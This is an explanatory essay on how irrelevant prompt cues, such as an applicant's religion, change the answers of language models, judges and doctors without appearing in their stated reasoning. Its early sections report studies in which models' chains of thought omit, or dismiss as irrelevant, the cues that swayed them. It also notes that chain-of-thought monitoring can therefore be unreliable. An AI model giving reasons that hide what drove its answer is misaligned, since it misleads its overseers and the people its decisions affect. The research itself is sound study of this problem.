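# How prompt cues sway a model's judgment without appearing in its reasoning

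## When an answer depends on something the reasoning leaves out

A language model can change its answer because of a detail that should make no difference, then give reasons that leave that detail out. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4 act as a loan officer and gave it two applications that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religious affiliation. The model rejected one and approved the other. Its written reasons were financial both times and did not cite religion. Both focused on the same debt-to-income ratio (the share of a person's income that goes to paying debts). The model treated that ratio as an insurmountable concern in the rejection, but judged that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed it in the approval.

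A bank employee who read only the rejection would find nothing odd in it, since debt is a common reason to reject an applicant. Someone would notice the problem only by comparing the two decisions, and in everyday use nobody writes the second application.

### What a model writes before it answers

A language model produces a continuation of the text it receives, which is called the prompt. The prompt may contain a question, instructions, a case file, earlier conversation or documents that other software has fetched. Unless the person writing the prompt adds guidance, nothing in it marks which sentences should affect the answer.

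A model acquires its decision rules through training, not from rules that developers write by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that developers first train a model on an immense number of examples, adjusting the strengths of its internal connections whenever it makes mistakes. They then refine it, for instance by rewarding outputs that people prefer. Claude Sonnet 4 has no line of code that makes it weigh an applicant's religion, so the effect had to be found by testing the model rather than by reading the program.

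If a user asks a model to work through a problem step by step, it writes out intermediate steps before its answer. These steps are called its chain of thought, and they are text generated by the model, like the rest of its output. Wei and colleagues, who popularised the method, left open whether the network is actually reasoning, although the name suggests that it is. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) contrasts this caveat with the confident title of their paper, which describes the technique as eliciting "reasoning".

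A reasoning model is one trained to write such steps before it responds, without being asked to. According to OpenAI, its reasoning models may produce from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words) as they break the prompt down and consider several approaches. The extra text helps with hard problems. But part of the training rewards a model for correct answers in mathematics or code, whether or not the steps report what produced those answers.

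Outsiders often cannot read the chain of thought. OpenAI does not release the raw text, but supplies a summary to developers who ask for one. Anthropic's documentation page *Thinking* describes much the same arrangement for Claude. A different model writes the summary, no setting returns the original, and the newer Claude models return no reasoning text unless the developer opts in. This makes omissions harder to interpret. If the summary of a loan decision doesn't mention religion, the chain of thought may not have mentioned it either, or the summarising model may have dropped it. Researchers also have to rely on summaries. In *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, Duzan and Cooper Stickland (2026) tested seven reasoning models and could read the full text for four, but only summaries for the three Claude models.

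Researchers call stated reasoning faithful to the degree that it reports what determined the answer. Anthropic gives the example of a student who receives a note before an exam saying that the answer is A. If the student picks A, the explanation is faithful if it says the note was part of the reason, and unfaithful if it gives a derivation without mentioning the note, however good the derivation looks. The same test applies to a chain of thought, to the explanation a model gives alongside its answer, and to the reasons a person gives for a decision.

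### Four cases

The student's note and the sentence about religion are both cues, meaning features of a prompt or case file that could change a judgment. A cue that points to one option of a question, as the note does, is an answer hint. The sentence about religion is an incidental detail because it doesn't name an answer. A number that a model or person sees before making a numerical estimate can act as an anchor.

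For any cue, we need to establish whether it affected the answer and whether the stated reasoning mentions it, which gives four possible cases.

| | The reasoning mentions the cue | The reasoning does not mention the cue |
|---|---|---|
| The cue moved the answer | Disclosed influence: the student picks A and cites the note | Unmentioned influence: the loan decision changes with the sentence on religion, and the reasons cover only finances |
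| The cue did not move the answer | Noted and set aside: the reasoning refers to the applicant's religion, and the decision would have been the same without it | Ignored: the decision would have been the same, and the reasoning covers only finances |

If a model's reasoning mentions a cue that influenced its answer, a reader can act on that information. For example, a loan officer who sees religion among the reasons can throw the decision out. But if the reasoning leaves the cue out, the reader has nothing to object to and can't tell from the reasoning whether the cue influenced the model or the model ignored it.

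Cases in the column where the reasoning mentions the cue are similarly ambiguous. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast brought up demographic facts far more often than the other models that Arcuschin and colleagues tested. In loan cases it would add that such a fact was "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". That may be true, but a model could also write it and still be swayed, and someone reading only the reasoning could not tell the difference. The reasoning is enough to place a case in a column, but to find its row, someone has to change the cue and see whether the answer changes.

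Arcuschin and colleagues treat the chain of thought as another output to examine and don't assume that it records the model's internal computation. Their findings hold whether or not an omission is deliberate.

### Relevance, effect and disclosure

Discussions of biased models tend to conflate three questions: whether a cue is relevant, whether it affected the answer, and whether the reasoning disclosed that effect.

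Whether a cue is relevant depends on the task, and people can decide this before running any model. Duzan and Cooper Stickland use cues that are irrelevant to a task's stated criteria. Some are hard to dispute, such as a medical triage patient's remark that Mercury is in retrograde, or the fact that a poem's author is vegan. Others are less clear. One prompt asks for help choosing a flight and mentions that people have criticised one of the airlines for its labour practices. Many travellers would consider that a good reason to choose another airline, so it is irrelevant only if the choice is supposed to rest on things like price and timing. Similarly, fluent Spanish is irrelevant to an IT job that doesn't require it, but essential for a translator. Arcuschin and colleagues avoid the issue by using "bias" descriptively, to mean a systematic shift in decisions, and leave whoever audits the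 model to judge whether the shift is improper. That's a sensible division of labour, but it means that a detected bias isn't necessarily a fault.

The standard way to measure a cue's causal effect on an answer is to compare pairs of prompts that are identical except for the cue. A pair in which the answer differs is called a switch. One switch is weak evidence that the cue changed the answer, because a model's output is usually partly random and the same prompt can produce an approval on one run and a rejection on the next. The loan example is stronger evidence because, over 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often.

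A cue's effect on a model's answer is not a sign of a mistake if the cue deserved some weight. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) reports an experiment that separates a cue's relevance from its effect by keeping the number the same and changing its source. Models estimated a quantity after seeing a figure that was either 1.5 times the true value or the true value divided by 1.5. The prompt attributed the figure either to an unrelated random-number generator or to a "reliable reference source". A careful estimator would lean towards the reference source and disregard the generator, so the gap between the two effects measures how far a model takes the source into account. However, a model that already knows the right answer may reasonably ignore both figures and therefore show no gap.

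Disclosure is harder to check than it sounds, because a chain of thought can mention a cue without any acknowledgment that the cue mattered. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) told models about a user's leanings, such as being liberal or conservative, and gave them a task on which people with different leanings disagree. A model might note the user's leaning once and argue for the matching side throughout, but never record a decision to tailor its answer. That reasoning would pass a test that looks only for a mention of the cue, but it fails Gema and colleagues' test, which requires a stated intent to tailor the answer.

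Arcuschin and colleagues use a different rule, under which dismissing a fact from the application as "not a factor" counts as citing it, but merely repeating the fact does not. This keeps them from reporting that a model left something out when it did raise the matter. But their definition of an unverbalized bias then excludes a model that dismisses religion as a factor and is swayed by it anyway, even though its reasoning is more directly misleading than silence would be. Two studies can therefore report different disclosure rates for the same transcripts, and a rate means little unless the reader knows what counted as a mention.

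The distinction between a cue's effect and its disclosure matters most when comparing remedies. A remedy can reduce the cue's influence on the answer, which is debiasing, or make the reasoning mention that influence more often, which is disclosure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cue switches the decision in 20 of 100 paired applications and the reasoning discloses its influence in 5 of those, leaving 15 cases of unmentioned influence. A debiasing remedy cuts the switches to 8, of which 2 are disclosed. A disclosure remedy leaves all 20 switches in place but raises the number disclosed to 14. Both reduce unmentioned influence to 6 cases, but under the second remedy the cue still switches 20 decisions, and the applicants are no better off unless someone reads the reasoning and reverses those decisions.

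### Anchoring and the anchoring index

A cue's influence can be measured most exactly when the cue is a number, and psychologists had worked out how to do this long before language models existed. Anchoring is the tendency of a numerical judgment to shift toward a number seen beforehand. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described it in 1974 as a bias "toward the initially presented values". *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) uses that phrase as its definition and adds that the values may be irrelevant. *What have I just done?* retells a well-known example in which people first asked whether the Mississippi River is longer or shorter than 2,000 miles then give larger estimates of its length than people first asked about 70 miles.

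Karen Jacowitz and Kahneman turned this into a measuring procedure in 1995. In *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, a calibration group first estimated a set of uncertain quantities without seeing any anchors. Jacowitz and Kahneman set the low anchor at the 15th percentile of those estimates and the high anchor at the 85th, so that neither was absurd. Other participants then judged whether the true value was above or below an anchor before giving their own estimate.

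The anchoring index compares how far the estimates moved with how far the anchors were apart:

anchoring index = (median estimate with the high anchor − median estimate with the low anchor) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor)

Suppose the anchors are 10 and 50. People who saw 10 give a median estimate of 22, and people who saw 50 give a median of 34. The medians differ by 12 and the anchors by 40, so the index is 12 ÷ 40 = 0.3. An index of 0 means the two medians are equal, and an index of 1 means the medians differ by as much as the anchors do. The formula uses medians because one wild guess can change an average a lot but barely changes a median.

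The procedure needs little change to work on models. The experiments in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) put the anchor in a sentence about a slot machine, placed before a factual question. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) reports tests with 100 answers per question under each anchor, and counts anchoring as obvious only when the difference is statistically significant and the index is above 0.4. The worked example, at 0.3, would fall below that threshold. The paper also drops the sign of the index, so estimates that move away from the anchors score the same as estimates that move towards them.

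Another variant suits quantities of very different sizes. The study with the random-number generator takes the logarithm of every estimate and anchor before subtracting, so the index compares ratios instead of differences. For the worked example, the result is ln(34/22) ÷ ln(50/10), or about 0.27. The two versions give similar results here, but they can diverge when the anchors span a wide range, so indices from different papers are not always comparable.

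The index measures only how much the number affects the estimates. It doesn't show whether the number was relevant, since estimates that follow a good reference source should also have a high index. It doesn't measure accuracy either. If the true value in the worked example were 28, both groups would be off by 6, and if it were 34, the group with the high anchor would be exactly right. Checking for disclosure is a separate step, which requires reading what each person or model wrote about how they reached the estimate.

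Anchoring may carry over from people to models better than other human biases do. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) tested several such biases on seven models, and anchoring was the only one that, on the whole, pushed the models in the same direction as it pushes people, though this result rests on just five test items.

The human examples in this comparison come from courts and clinics because judges and doctors make expert judgments and record their reasons. Researchers have also tested both groups by changing only one detail of a case to see whether the decision changes.

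## Irrelevant numbers and facts in judges' decisions

Criminal law usually gives judges a range of sentences rather than an exact number, so sentencing is a natural place to look for anchoring. Judges disagree widely about the number even when they read the same file. *Blind or Biased?* (Englich, 2006) describes two case files that legal experts helped to write, one about a shoplifter and one about a rape. Experienced judges considered the files realistic and complete, but their decisions ranged from acquittal to fifteen months in prison for the shoplifter, and from acquittal to five and a half years in the rape case. Englich and two other psychologists tested whether a meaningless number could explain some of that variation.

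### A journalist, a random number and a pair of dice

In the first study in *Playing Dice with Criminal Sentences* (Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, 2006), legal professionals read the rape file and then imagined a call from a journalist. The journalist asked half of them whether the sentence would be higher or lower than one year, and asked the other half the same question about three years. A journalist has no standing in a trial, so the number should not have affected the sentence.

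In the second study, practising judges and prosecutors with an average of thirteen years' experience read the shoplifting file, about a woman who had stolen from a supermarket for the twelfth time. They read that the prosecutor demanded either three or nine months on probation, and the instructions stated that this number was random and had no legal expertise behind it. Participants said whether the demand was too low, too high or just right, then set a sentence as if they were the judge.

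Some participants might not have believed the instructions, so in the third study participants threw dice to produce the demand themselves and wrote the result on their own questionnaire. The researchers had loaded the dice so that the result was always three or nine.

| Study and case | Participants | Source of the number | Low and high anchor | Mean sentence after each | Anchoring index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
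| 1, rape | 42 legal professionals | Journalist's question | 12 and 36 months | 25 and 33 months | 0.33 |
| 2, shoplifting | 39 judges and prosecutors | Demand declared random | 3 and 9 months | 4 and 6 months | 0.33 |
| 3, shoplifting | 52 junior lawyers | Dice | 3 and 9 months | 5.3 and 7.8 months | 0.42 |

The last column uses Jacowitz and Kahneman's formula with means in place of medians. In each study, the average sentence moved by at least a third of the distance between the anchors.

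The participants in the dice study were junior lawyers with their first experience of criminal courts, not practising judges, though it is famous as a study of judges. Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) describes them as judges with more than fifteen years on the bench. *Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments?* (Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie, 2015) also describes them as judges, and misreports the shoplifting case as a robbery. The second study did include practising judges, but some of its 39 participants were prosecutors.

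Englich and colleagues report that expertise did not reduce the effect. *Anchoring effect*, by Mussweiler, Englich and Strack, describes an earlier experiment that partly supports this. Trial judges with an average of more than 15 years' experience considered a demand of either 34 or 12 months from a computer science student playing the prosecutor. The higher demand added almost 8 months to their sentences. The difference is large, but 16 judges are too few to establish that veterans and beginners are equally susceptible. Englich adds that experienced judges felt much more certain of their sentences than junior lawyers did, although the anchors had influenced both groups.

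In the dice study, 79 percent of participants said no when asked whether the number from the dice was relevant to their decision. Because it was a yes-or-no question, we can't tell whether they sincerely believed the number had no effect or meant that it shouldn't have any.

In the fourth study, Englich and colleagues found that incriminating arguments came to mind more easily for participants after a high anchor than after a low one. The anchor had apparently changed how participants thought about the case as well as the figure they wrote down.

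### Damages and sentences set by sitting judges

Law professors Rachlinski and Guthrie and federal magistrate judge Wistrich run experiments at judicial education conferences, using hypothetical cases. In one experiment, federal magistrate judges set damages for a plaintiff whom a delivery truck had badly injured. Half of them first ruled on a motion to dismiss the case on the ground that it was worth less than the $75,000 minimum for a federal court. Nearly all rejected this frivolous motion. The judges who ruled on it then awarded an average of $882,000, compared with $1,249,000 from the judges who never saw it.

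Another experiment concerned a woman whose supervisor had racially abused her and then fired her for complaining. She testified that she had seen a similar plaintiff win on a "court TV show". The median award was $6,250 among administrative law judges who were not told how much that plaintiff had won, and $50,000 among those who were told it was $415,300.

Numbers influenced judges even when legal rules barred their use. Bankruptcy judges had to set a new interest rate on a trucker's loan, and read a reminder that the Supreme Court had ruled the original rate irrelevant. Judges who learned that the original rate was 21 percent still set a higher rate than judges who did not. Settlement demands also affected judges' awards, even though the rules of evidence required judges to disregard them.

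In their 2015 article, Rachlinski and colleagues report four further studies with more than 600 trial judges in three countries. Judges imposed shorter sentences when they had to state them in months rather than years. Telling judges about a legal cap on damages raised their awards. The order in which judges sentenced two defendants also affected the sentences, which suggests that a judge's own previous decision can act as an anchor.

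Most of these numbers arguably carried some information. The motion to dismiss could have signalled that the defendant thought the case was worth little, and a lender might charge 21 percent because the borrower is a bad risk. Rachlinski and colleagues make this point, and single out the dice as the only plainly irrelevant anchor in the earlier research on judges. They also suspect that participants may not have taken the task seriously, because dice are so odd in a sentencing exercise.

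### The pooled effect and its limits

*Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making* (Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, 2021) pooled 29 studies of this kind, with 8,549 participants and 93 measured effects. It expresses each effect as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of answers within a group. The effect was 0.58 between people who saw an anchor and people who saw none, and 0.91 between people who saw a high anchor and people who saw a low one. By the usual rule of thumb, the first is a medium effect and the second a large one.

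The true values are probably smaller, because studies that find no effect are less likely to be published. When Bystranowski and colleagues estimated the missing results and added them, the two figures fell to 0.40 and 0.62. This correction is rough and works poorly when the studies differ as much as these do.

Legal professionals showed slightly smaller effects than laypeople in both kinds of comparison (0.49 against 0.64, and 0.84 against 0.94), but neither difference was statistically significant. The professional group also includes 244 law students. In comparisons with an unanchored group, irrelevant anchors had an effect of 0.52, only slightly below the 0.59 for relevant ones. But the "irrelevant" category ranges from the cost of renovating a courtroom to evidence that a judge may not use, so the 0.52 is weak evidence about the effect of purely random numbers.

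*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a much larger analysis, combines 2,601 effects from all fields and finds a large average (0.825, on a scale very close to Cohen's d). But the evidence points to a reduced effect, or none, when the anchor is a random number. This casts more doubt on findings like the dice study's. That study had an effect of 0.80 with only 52 participants, and small studies that reach significance tend to overestimate effects.

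Attempts to repeat the legal findings have had mixed results. GBS Schweiz's *Cognitive biases in the law* describes a survey in which Schweizer tested 415 Swiss judges for ten biases. Bystranowski and colleagues calculate anchoring effects of about 0.6 from his data. *Combined anchoring* reports a preregistered experiment (its plan was fixed before data collection) with 475 German law students. Demands from the prosecution and the defence both affected the sentence, but their order made no difference. This undercuts Englich's suggestion that defendants might do better if the defence spoke first.

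Other results are weaker. Rachlinski and colleagues used the television award again in 2015, and from that study Bystranowski and colleagues extract effects of 0.33 for a low figure and 0.14 for a high one, compared with 0.69 in the original experiment. In a study by Englich, a spectator's shout of "Give him five years" or "Set him free" had an effect of 0.92 in one half of the sample and 0.16 in the other. Arguably relevant numbers do seem to affect legal judgments reliably, but it is much less certain that dice would affect a large sample of sitting judges.

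### Records from real courts

Anchoring is harder to identify in court files than in experiments. German judges' sentences follow prosecutors' demands, but prosecutors ask for more when the crime is worse, so the two would rise together even if no judge anchored on the demand. Clerical errors make anchoring easier to identify because they change the number without changing the crime. Rachlinski and colleagues cite a study of Maryland courts in which officials had filled in sentencing forms incorrectly, and the mistaken recommendations influenced the sentences.

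The best-known field result comes from Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011), who examined 1,112 rulings by Israeli parole judges. The share of favourable rulings fell from about 65 percent at the start of each session to nearly zero at the end, then returned to about 65 percent after a meal break. In *Court rulings depend partly on when the judge last had a snack*, The Economist wrote that cynics about justice "now have proof".

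Danziger and colleagues found that judges granted parole less often as a break approached, but this doesn't establish that hunger swayed them, because the order of the cases was not random. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011) found that prisoners without a lawyer, who succeed less often, tended to come last before a break. Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline remained after they accounted for legal representation. Glöckner (2016) then showed by simulation that sensible scheduling could produce much of the pattern. Favourable rulings take longer, so a judge who avoids starting a long case just before lunch will leave mostly rejections for the end of the session. Hunger may still play some part, but the data can't isolate its effect.

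### Accounts of anchoring and the reasons they predict

Psychologists disagree about why anchors work, and their accounts imply different things about the reasons a judge would give afterwards.

The simplest explanation is that people treat the number as a hint. Someone who hears a prosecutor ask for 34 months may reasonably infer that the right sentence is close to that, and should have no trouble saying that they did. This probably explains part of the effect of real demands and asking prices, but not the effect of dice rolls, which carry no information about the right sentence.

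Tversky and Kahneman originally explained anchoring as insufficient adjustment. People start from the anchor, move away from it in the right direction and stop at the first value that seems acceptable. These steps are deliberate, so a judge could report them, for example by saying that nine months was too harsh for shoplifting and six seemed about right. Bystranowski and colleagues mention a mock-jury study in which participants reported something similar, admitting that they picked a figure from the defendant's financial statement and calculated damages from it.

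Mussweiler and colleagues point out that a plausible anchor gives people no reason to adjust, so this account doesn't explain why plausible anchors still affect judgments. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* reports no evidence that people adjust in a single direction away from an anchor.

Mussweiler and colleagues favour an explanation called selective accessibility. A judge who asks whether nine months might be right looks for facts in the file that would justify it, such as the eleven earlier thefts, and still has those facts in mind when she chooses a sentence. Her reasons would then be true and would have influenced her decision, but the anchor would have skewed which facts came to mind. She would have no reason to mention the number, because she would believe she had based the sentence on the thefts.

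The fourth study by Englich and colleagues supports the selective accessibility account, as does the finding that an anchor for the height of the Brandenburg Gate has less effect on estimates of its width. If the number alone caused the effect, the dimension shouldn't matter. But selective accessibility also implies that anchors should have more effect when people first have to compare them with the answer. In Bystranowski and colleagues' comparisons with an unanchored group, this step made almost no difference (0.59 with it and 0.58 without).

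Frederick and Mochon offer a third mechanism, scale distortion, in which the anchor changes what the response scale means to a person but not their view of the object. In one of Frederick and Mochon's experiments, described by Rachlinski and colleagues, people who had just estimated a raccoon's weight gave lower estimates of a giraffe's weight in pounds than people who started with the giraffe. But estimating the raccoon's weight did not change their estimates of the giraffe's height, or of how many grand pianos would balance it.

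A judge affected in this way would see the crime as equally serious after either anchor and could give identical written reasons for different sentences. No reader could find the anchor's influence in those reasons.

The legal evidence does not settle which account is right. Chapman and Bornstein found that raising a plaintiff's demand in a personal injury case increased mock jurors' awards without changing how severe they thought the harm was, which fits scale distortion. But higher demands also made people think it more likely that the defendant had caused the injury. That fits selective accessibility, since a change in the dollar scale should not affect judgments about whether the defendant caused the injury. Both mechanisms may operate, perhaps in the same juror.

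Northcraft and Neale asked estate agents and business students to value a house after reading a booklet that contained a high or low listing price, and asked them directly whether that price had influenced them. In Kahneman's retelling, the anchoring index was 0.41 for the agents and 0.48 for the students. The students conceded that the listing price had influenced them, but the agents insisted that it had not. In this study, expertise reduced the anchor's effect only slightly, but made people much less willing, or able, to admit it.

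### A sympathetic defendant and silent reasons

Studies of anchoring seldom collect written reasons like those a court would publish. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) collected such reasons and used a non-numerical cue. They gave 32 US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal based on a real case from an international criminal tribunal. The judges received a statement of facts, a precedent, and legal briefs focused on one easily understandable issue of law, and had to affirm or reverse the conviction.

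The experiment varied the precedent and the defendant independently. The precedent either favoured the defendant or went against him, but was always weak enough for a judge to depart from it. The defendant was either a sympathetic figure who had shown remorse or an unsympathetic one who had not. Each judge saw only one of the four resulting versions of the file. Spamann and Klöhn also described the design to law professors, who predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant.

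The professors were wrong. The precedent had no detectable effect, while the rate at which judges affirmed the conviction differed by 45 percentage points between the two defendants. The judges' written reasons discussed the precedent, other legal considerations and policy, but did not mention the defendant's characteristics.

The sample was small, with 32 judges and about 16 for each defendant, so the 45-point gap amounts to roughly seven judges. The gap is unlikely to be chance (Spamann and Klöhn report p < .01), but a rough calculation puts the margin of error at about 30 points either way, so the true difference could be anywhere from 15 to 75 points. The same margin applies to the effect of the precedent, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect of 20 points. The precedent was also weak by design, so the experiment doesn't show that federal judges ignore precedent in general.

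Remorse was irrelevant to these judges' decisions because they were reviewing a conviction, and how someone feels about his conduct afterwards has no bearing on whether it met the legal definition of the crime. They would have had a good reason to consider remorse if they had been choosing a sentence. Courts often do so, since a remorseful offender may deserve less punishment or be less likely to reoffend. If the judges did think remorse was relevant to the conviction, it is odd that none of them cited it.

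Later work supports the main result, but not fully independently. *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision Making?* (2024) compares 31 federal judges with 91 students from elite US law schools using the same experimental design, and finds that the judges followed their sympathies while the students followed the law. The judges appear to be largely those from the original experiment, so only the student result is new. The difference between the two groups is a reason for caution about studies that use students in place of judges, such as *Combined anchoring*.

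*Judges in the Lab* (Spamann et al., 2021) tested 299 judges from seven countries and added a short, medium or long sentence as an anchor. The effect of precedent was again barely detectable, and its estimated size was smaller than that of the defendant's character or the anchor. Other researchers have since given the original case to OpenAI's GPT-4o.

Each judge decided only one version of the case, so the experiment can show that the defendant's character affected the group's decisions, but not which judges it affected. Many would have voted the same way for either defendant, and the reasons they gave may have been complete. The experiment also can't show whether the others were unaware of the influence or knew about it and left it out of their reasons. A judicial opinion is a public justification, so a judge who felt sorry for the defendant would know not to mention it.

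### Telling more than we can know

The judges may have been unaware of what influenced them, a possibility psychologists have long considered. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgments. In one demonstration, shoppers compared four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and chose the best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the rightmost almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and almost everyone denied that it could have had an effect when asked directly.

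Nisbett and Wilson argued that people answer such questions by consulting a theory, usually a shared one, about what would plausibly cause a choice like theirs. Shoppers know that good stockings are well knitted, so they cite the knit. If the theory is right, the report will be accurate, but only in the way that an outsider's guess could be. As evidence, Nisbett and Wilson showed that observers who only read about an experiment often name the same causes as its participants. Spamann and Klöhn's results fit this explanation rather well. The law professors, who had not decided the case, expected precedent to matter most, and the judges did write about precedent.

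Smith and Miller (1978) replied that the test was unfair. Nisbett and Wilson often established a cause by comparing groups, but each participant belonged to only one group and could not see the comparison. Participants' failure to report a difference between groups is therefore weak evidence that they lacked introspection. Smith and Miller also complained that the theory was difficult to refute, since Nisbett and Wilson could attribute any accurate report to a lucky guess. The first objection applies equally to the judges, who each saw a single defendant. It weakens the claim that they lacked insight into their own minds, but it doesn't make the reasons they gave more informative to the man whose appeal they rejected.

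Ericsson and Simon (1980) argued that the accuracy of people's reports of their own thinking depends on when and how the researcher asks for them. People who think aloud during a task can report what they are attending to quite accurately. People asked afterwards why they did something often have to reconstruct an answer, and Nisbett and Wilson found most of their errors in these reconstructions. On this view, people's reports are useful evidence about the steps they were conscious of, but poor evidence about influences they never noticed.

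Newell and Shanks (2014) questioned whether the shoppers were mistaken. Position can't make a stocking look better by itself. More likely, the shoppers examined the pairs from left to right and, finding no real difference, tended to prefer the latest one. A shopper who said she chose the last pair for its quality may have correctly reported her comparison, and position mattered only because it determined the order in which she compared the pairs. Selective accessibility would make a judge's reasons accurate in the same limited sense. If she gives the shoplifter eight months and cites the eleven earlier thefts, she may really have weighed those thefts, even though she would have given them less weight if the dice had come up three.

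## First labels and salient details in doctors' decisions

In an emergency department, a triage nurse notes why the patient has come, and the doctor often reads that note before seeing the patient. *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making* (Ly, Shekelle and Song, 2023) uses records from 104 US Veterans Affairs facilities to examine whether the wording of these notes affects which tests doctors order.

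### A triage note that names heart failure

All the patients had a diagnosis of congestive heart failure, meaning that the heart pumps blood too weakly, and had arrived short of breath. Heart failure often causes breathlessness, but so does a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs that can be fatal. Some triage notes gave only the symptom, while others also named the existing diagnosis, as in "SOB/CHF". The study covers 108,019 visits between 2011 and 2018, and the note named heart failure in 4,392 of them. (The paper's abstract calls the 108,019 patients, but its results section counts visits.)

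| Outcome | Note names heart failure | Note does not | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor tests for a lung clot | 8.8% | 13.4% | −4.6 points (−5.7 to −3.5) |
| Time from arrival to that test | 90.4 minutes | 74.9 minutes | +15.5 minutes (5.7 to 25.3) |
| Doctor orders BNP, a blood test for worsening heart failure | 78.0% | 71.1% | +6.9 points (4.3 to 9.4) |
| Clot found during the visit | 0.08% | 0.23% | −0.15 points (−0.23 to −0.08) |
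| Clot found within 30 days, including during the visit | 1.2% | 1.1% | +0.06 points (−0.23 to 0.36) |

Ly and colleagues adjusted these figures for age, medical history and vital signs. They also compared visits to the same doctor, so the gap can't simply reflect some doctors ordering more tests than others.

The case for bias depends on the last row. Patients whose notes named heart failure turned out to have about as many clots as the others, although doctors tested them a third less often. If such a note were good evidence against a clot, doctors would be right to test less, but these patients should also have had fewer clots. Since doctors found fewer of these clots during the visit, Ly and colleagues conclude that the label delayed some diagnoses.

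The evidence for delayed diagnosis is much thinner than the evidence for reduced testing. Among patients with no earlier clot diagnosis, doctors found a clot during 2 of 4,219 visits with the label and 231 of 97,699 without it. Within 30 days, the totals were 43 and 1,081. Doctors therefore caught about 5 percent of the clots in the labeled group at the initial visit, compared with 21 percent in the unlabeled group. At the higher rate, they would have caught nine clots in the labeled group instead of two, so the finding rests on roughly seven patients.

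The interval in the last row is also consistent with a real difference in risk. It includes a clot rate 0.23 percentage points lower with the label, about a fifth of the usual 1.1 percent. A difference that large could justify some of the drop in testing, though probably not all of it.

### Why the two groups were not alike

Patients did not receive the labels at random. Among those whose note named heart failure, 43.6 percent had spent time in hospital for it in the previous year, compared with 25.5 percent of the others. They were also less likely to have a fast heart rate (13.7 against 21.2 percent), low blood oxygen (7.1 against 12.7 percent) or recent cancer (12.8 against 16.0 percent). A fast heart rate and recent cancer both make a clot more likely, so doctors had legitimate reasons to suspect one less often in this group.

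Adjusting for these differences reduced the gap in testing only from 5.2 to 4.6 points, and a smaller sample of closely matched visits gave similar results. But the adjustment relied on the records, which covered only four of the seven items in the Wells score, a standard checklist for estimating the risk of a clot. The records did not show whether a patient was coughing up blood or had signs of a clot in the leg. A nurse might also have written "CHF" because she knew the patient kept coming back with the same problem.

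Ly and colleagues acknowledge another possibility, patient cueing. A patient who believes his heart is acting up may tell the nurse so, and then tell the doctor the same thing. The doctor would still be responding to an early suggestion, but from the patient rather than the note. Walsh-Blackmore, reviewing the study for JournalFeed, adds that some of the tests counted, which include chest scans and leg ultrasound, aren't used only to look for a lung clot.

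Equal clot rates don't fully solve this problem either. Doctors decide whom to test from what they can see at the time, and one group can have fewer patients who look as if they have a clot even if both groups have the same average risk. I still expect the label to explain part of the gap, because the gap barely shrank after adjustment, but we can't tell from the records how large that part is.

Ly and colleagues call the effect anchoring, although the note contains no number and is closer to an answer hint. Replying to two critics in *Anchoring to a Diagnosis?*, Ly and Song (2023) agree that earlier research on anchoring had focused on numbers and that controlled experiments on diagnostic labels would be useful.

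### Experiments that assigned the cue

Randomly assigned numbers do shift doctors' estimates. In *The Influence of Irrelevant Anchors on the Judgments and Choices*, Brewer, Chapman and colleagues (2007) sent family doctors in Iowa a description of a 32-year-old woman with a cough, chest pain and a low fever, and 191 replied. The researchers deliberately included some findings that suggested a lung clot and some that didn't. Half the doctors first said whether the chance of a clot was above or below 1 percent, and the other half whether it was above or below 90 percent. The first group then estimated the chance at 23 percent on average, and the second at 53 percent. The anchoring index is therefore 30 ÷ 89, or 0.34, about the same as in the sentencing experiments.

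However, the anchor had no detectable effect on how aggressively the doctors chose to act. Their options ranged from waiting to ordering scans to hospital admission or blood thinners. In a companion experiment with HIV-positive patients, the anchor also changed the patients' estimates of the risk to a partner but not the treatment they recommended.

Brewer and colleagues prefer an explanation that combines two mechanisms from the courtroom research. Through selective accessibility, a high anchor would bring signs of a clot to mind and so encourage treatment. Scale distortion would discourage treatment by making an estimate of 50 percent feel low to a doctor who had just considered 90, so the two effects could cancel out. A simpler possibility is that the measure was too coarse, since for 112 of the 174 doctors whose choices they scored, the most aggressive step was to order a test.

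*Selective processing of clinical information related to correct and incorrect diagnoses* (Staal, Alsma and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment closer to the triage note. Nineteen residents (doctors in specialist training) were given twelve written cases, each with a provisional diagnosis that supposedly came from a colleague. They got 57 percent of cases right when the suggestion was correct and 20 percent when it was wrong. Every case came with a suggestion, so the 37-point gap combines the help from correct suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. The residents' average confidence was between 64 and 67 percent whether they were right or wrong, and whichever suggestion they had seen.

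Silvia Mamede and colleagues in Rotterdam studied a less direct cue, a recent case that resembles the current one. In *Effect of availability bias and reflective reasoning on diagnostic accuracy* (2010), 36 residents first judged whether the diagnoses given for six cases were plausible. They then diagnosed eight new cases, four of which resembled earlier ones but involved different diseases. Second-year residents scored 1.55 out of 4 on the look-alikes and 2.19 on the other four. First-year residents showed the opposite pattern, scoring 2.03 and 1.42, so there was no effect overall.

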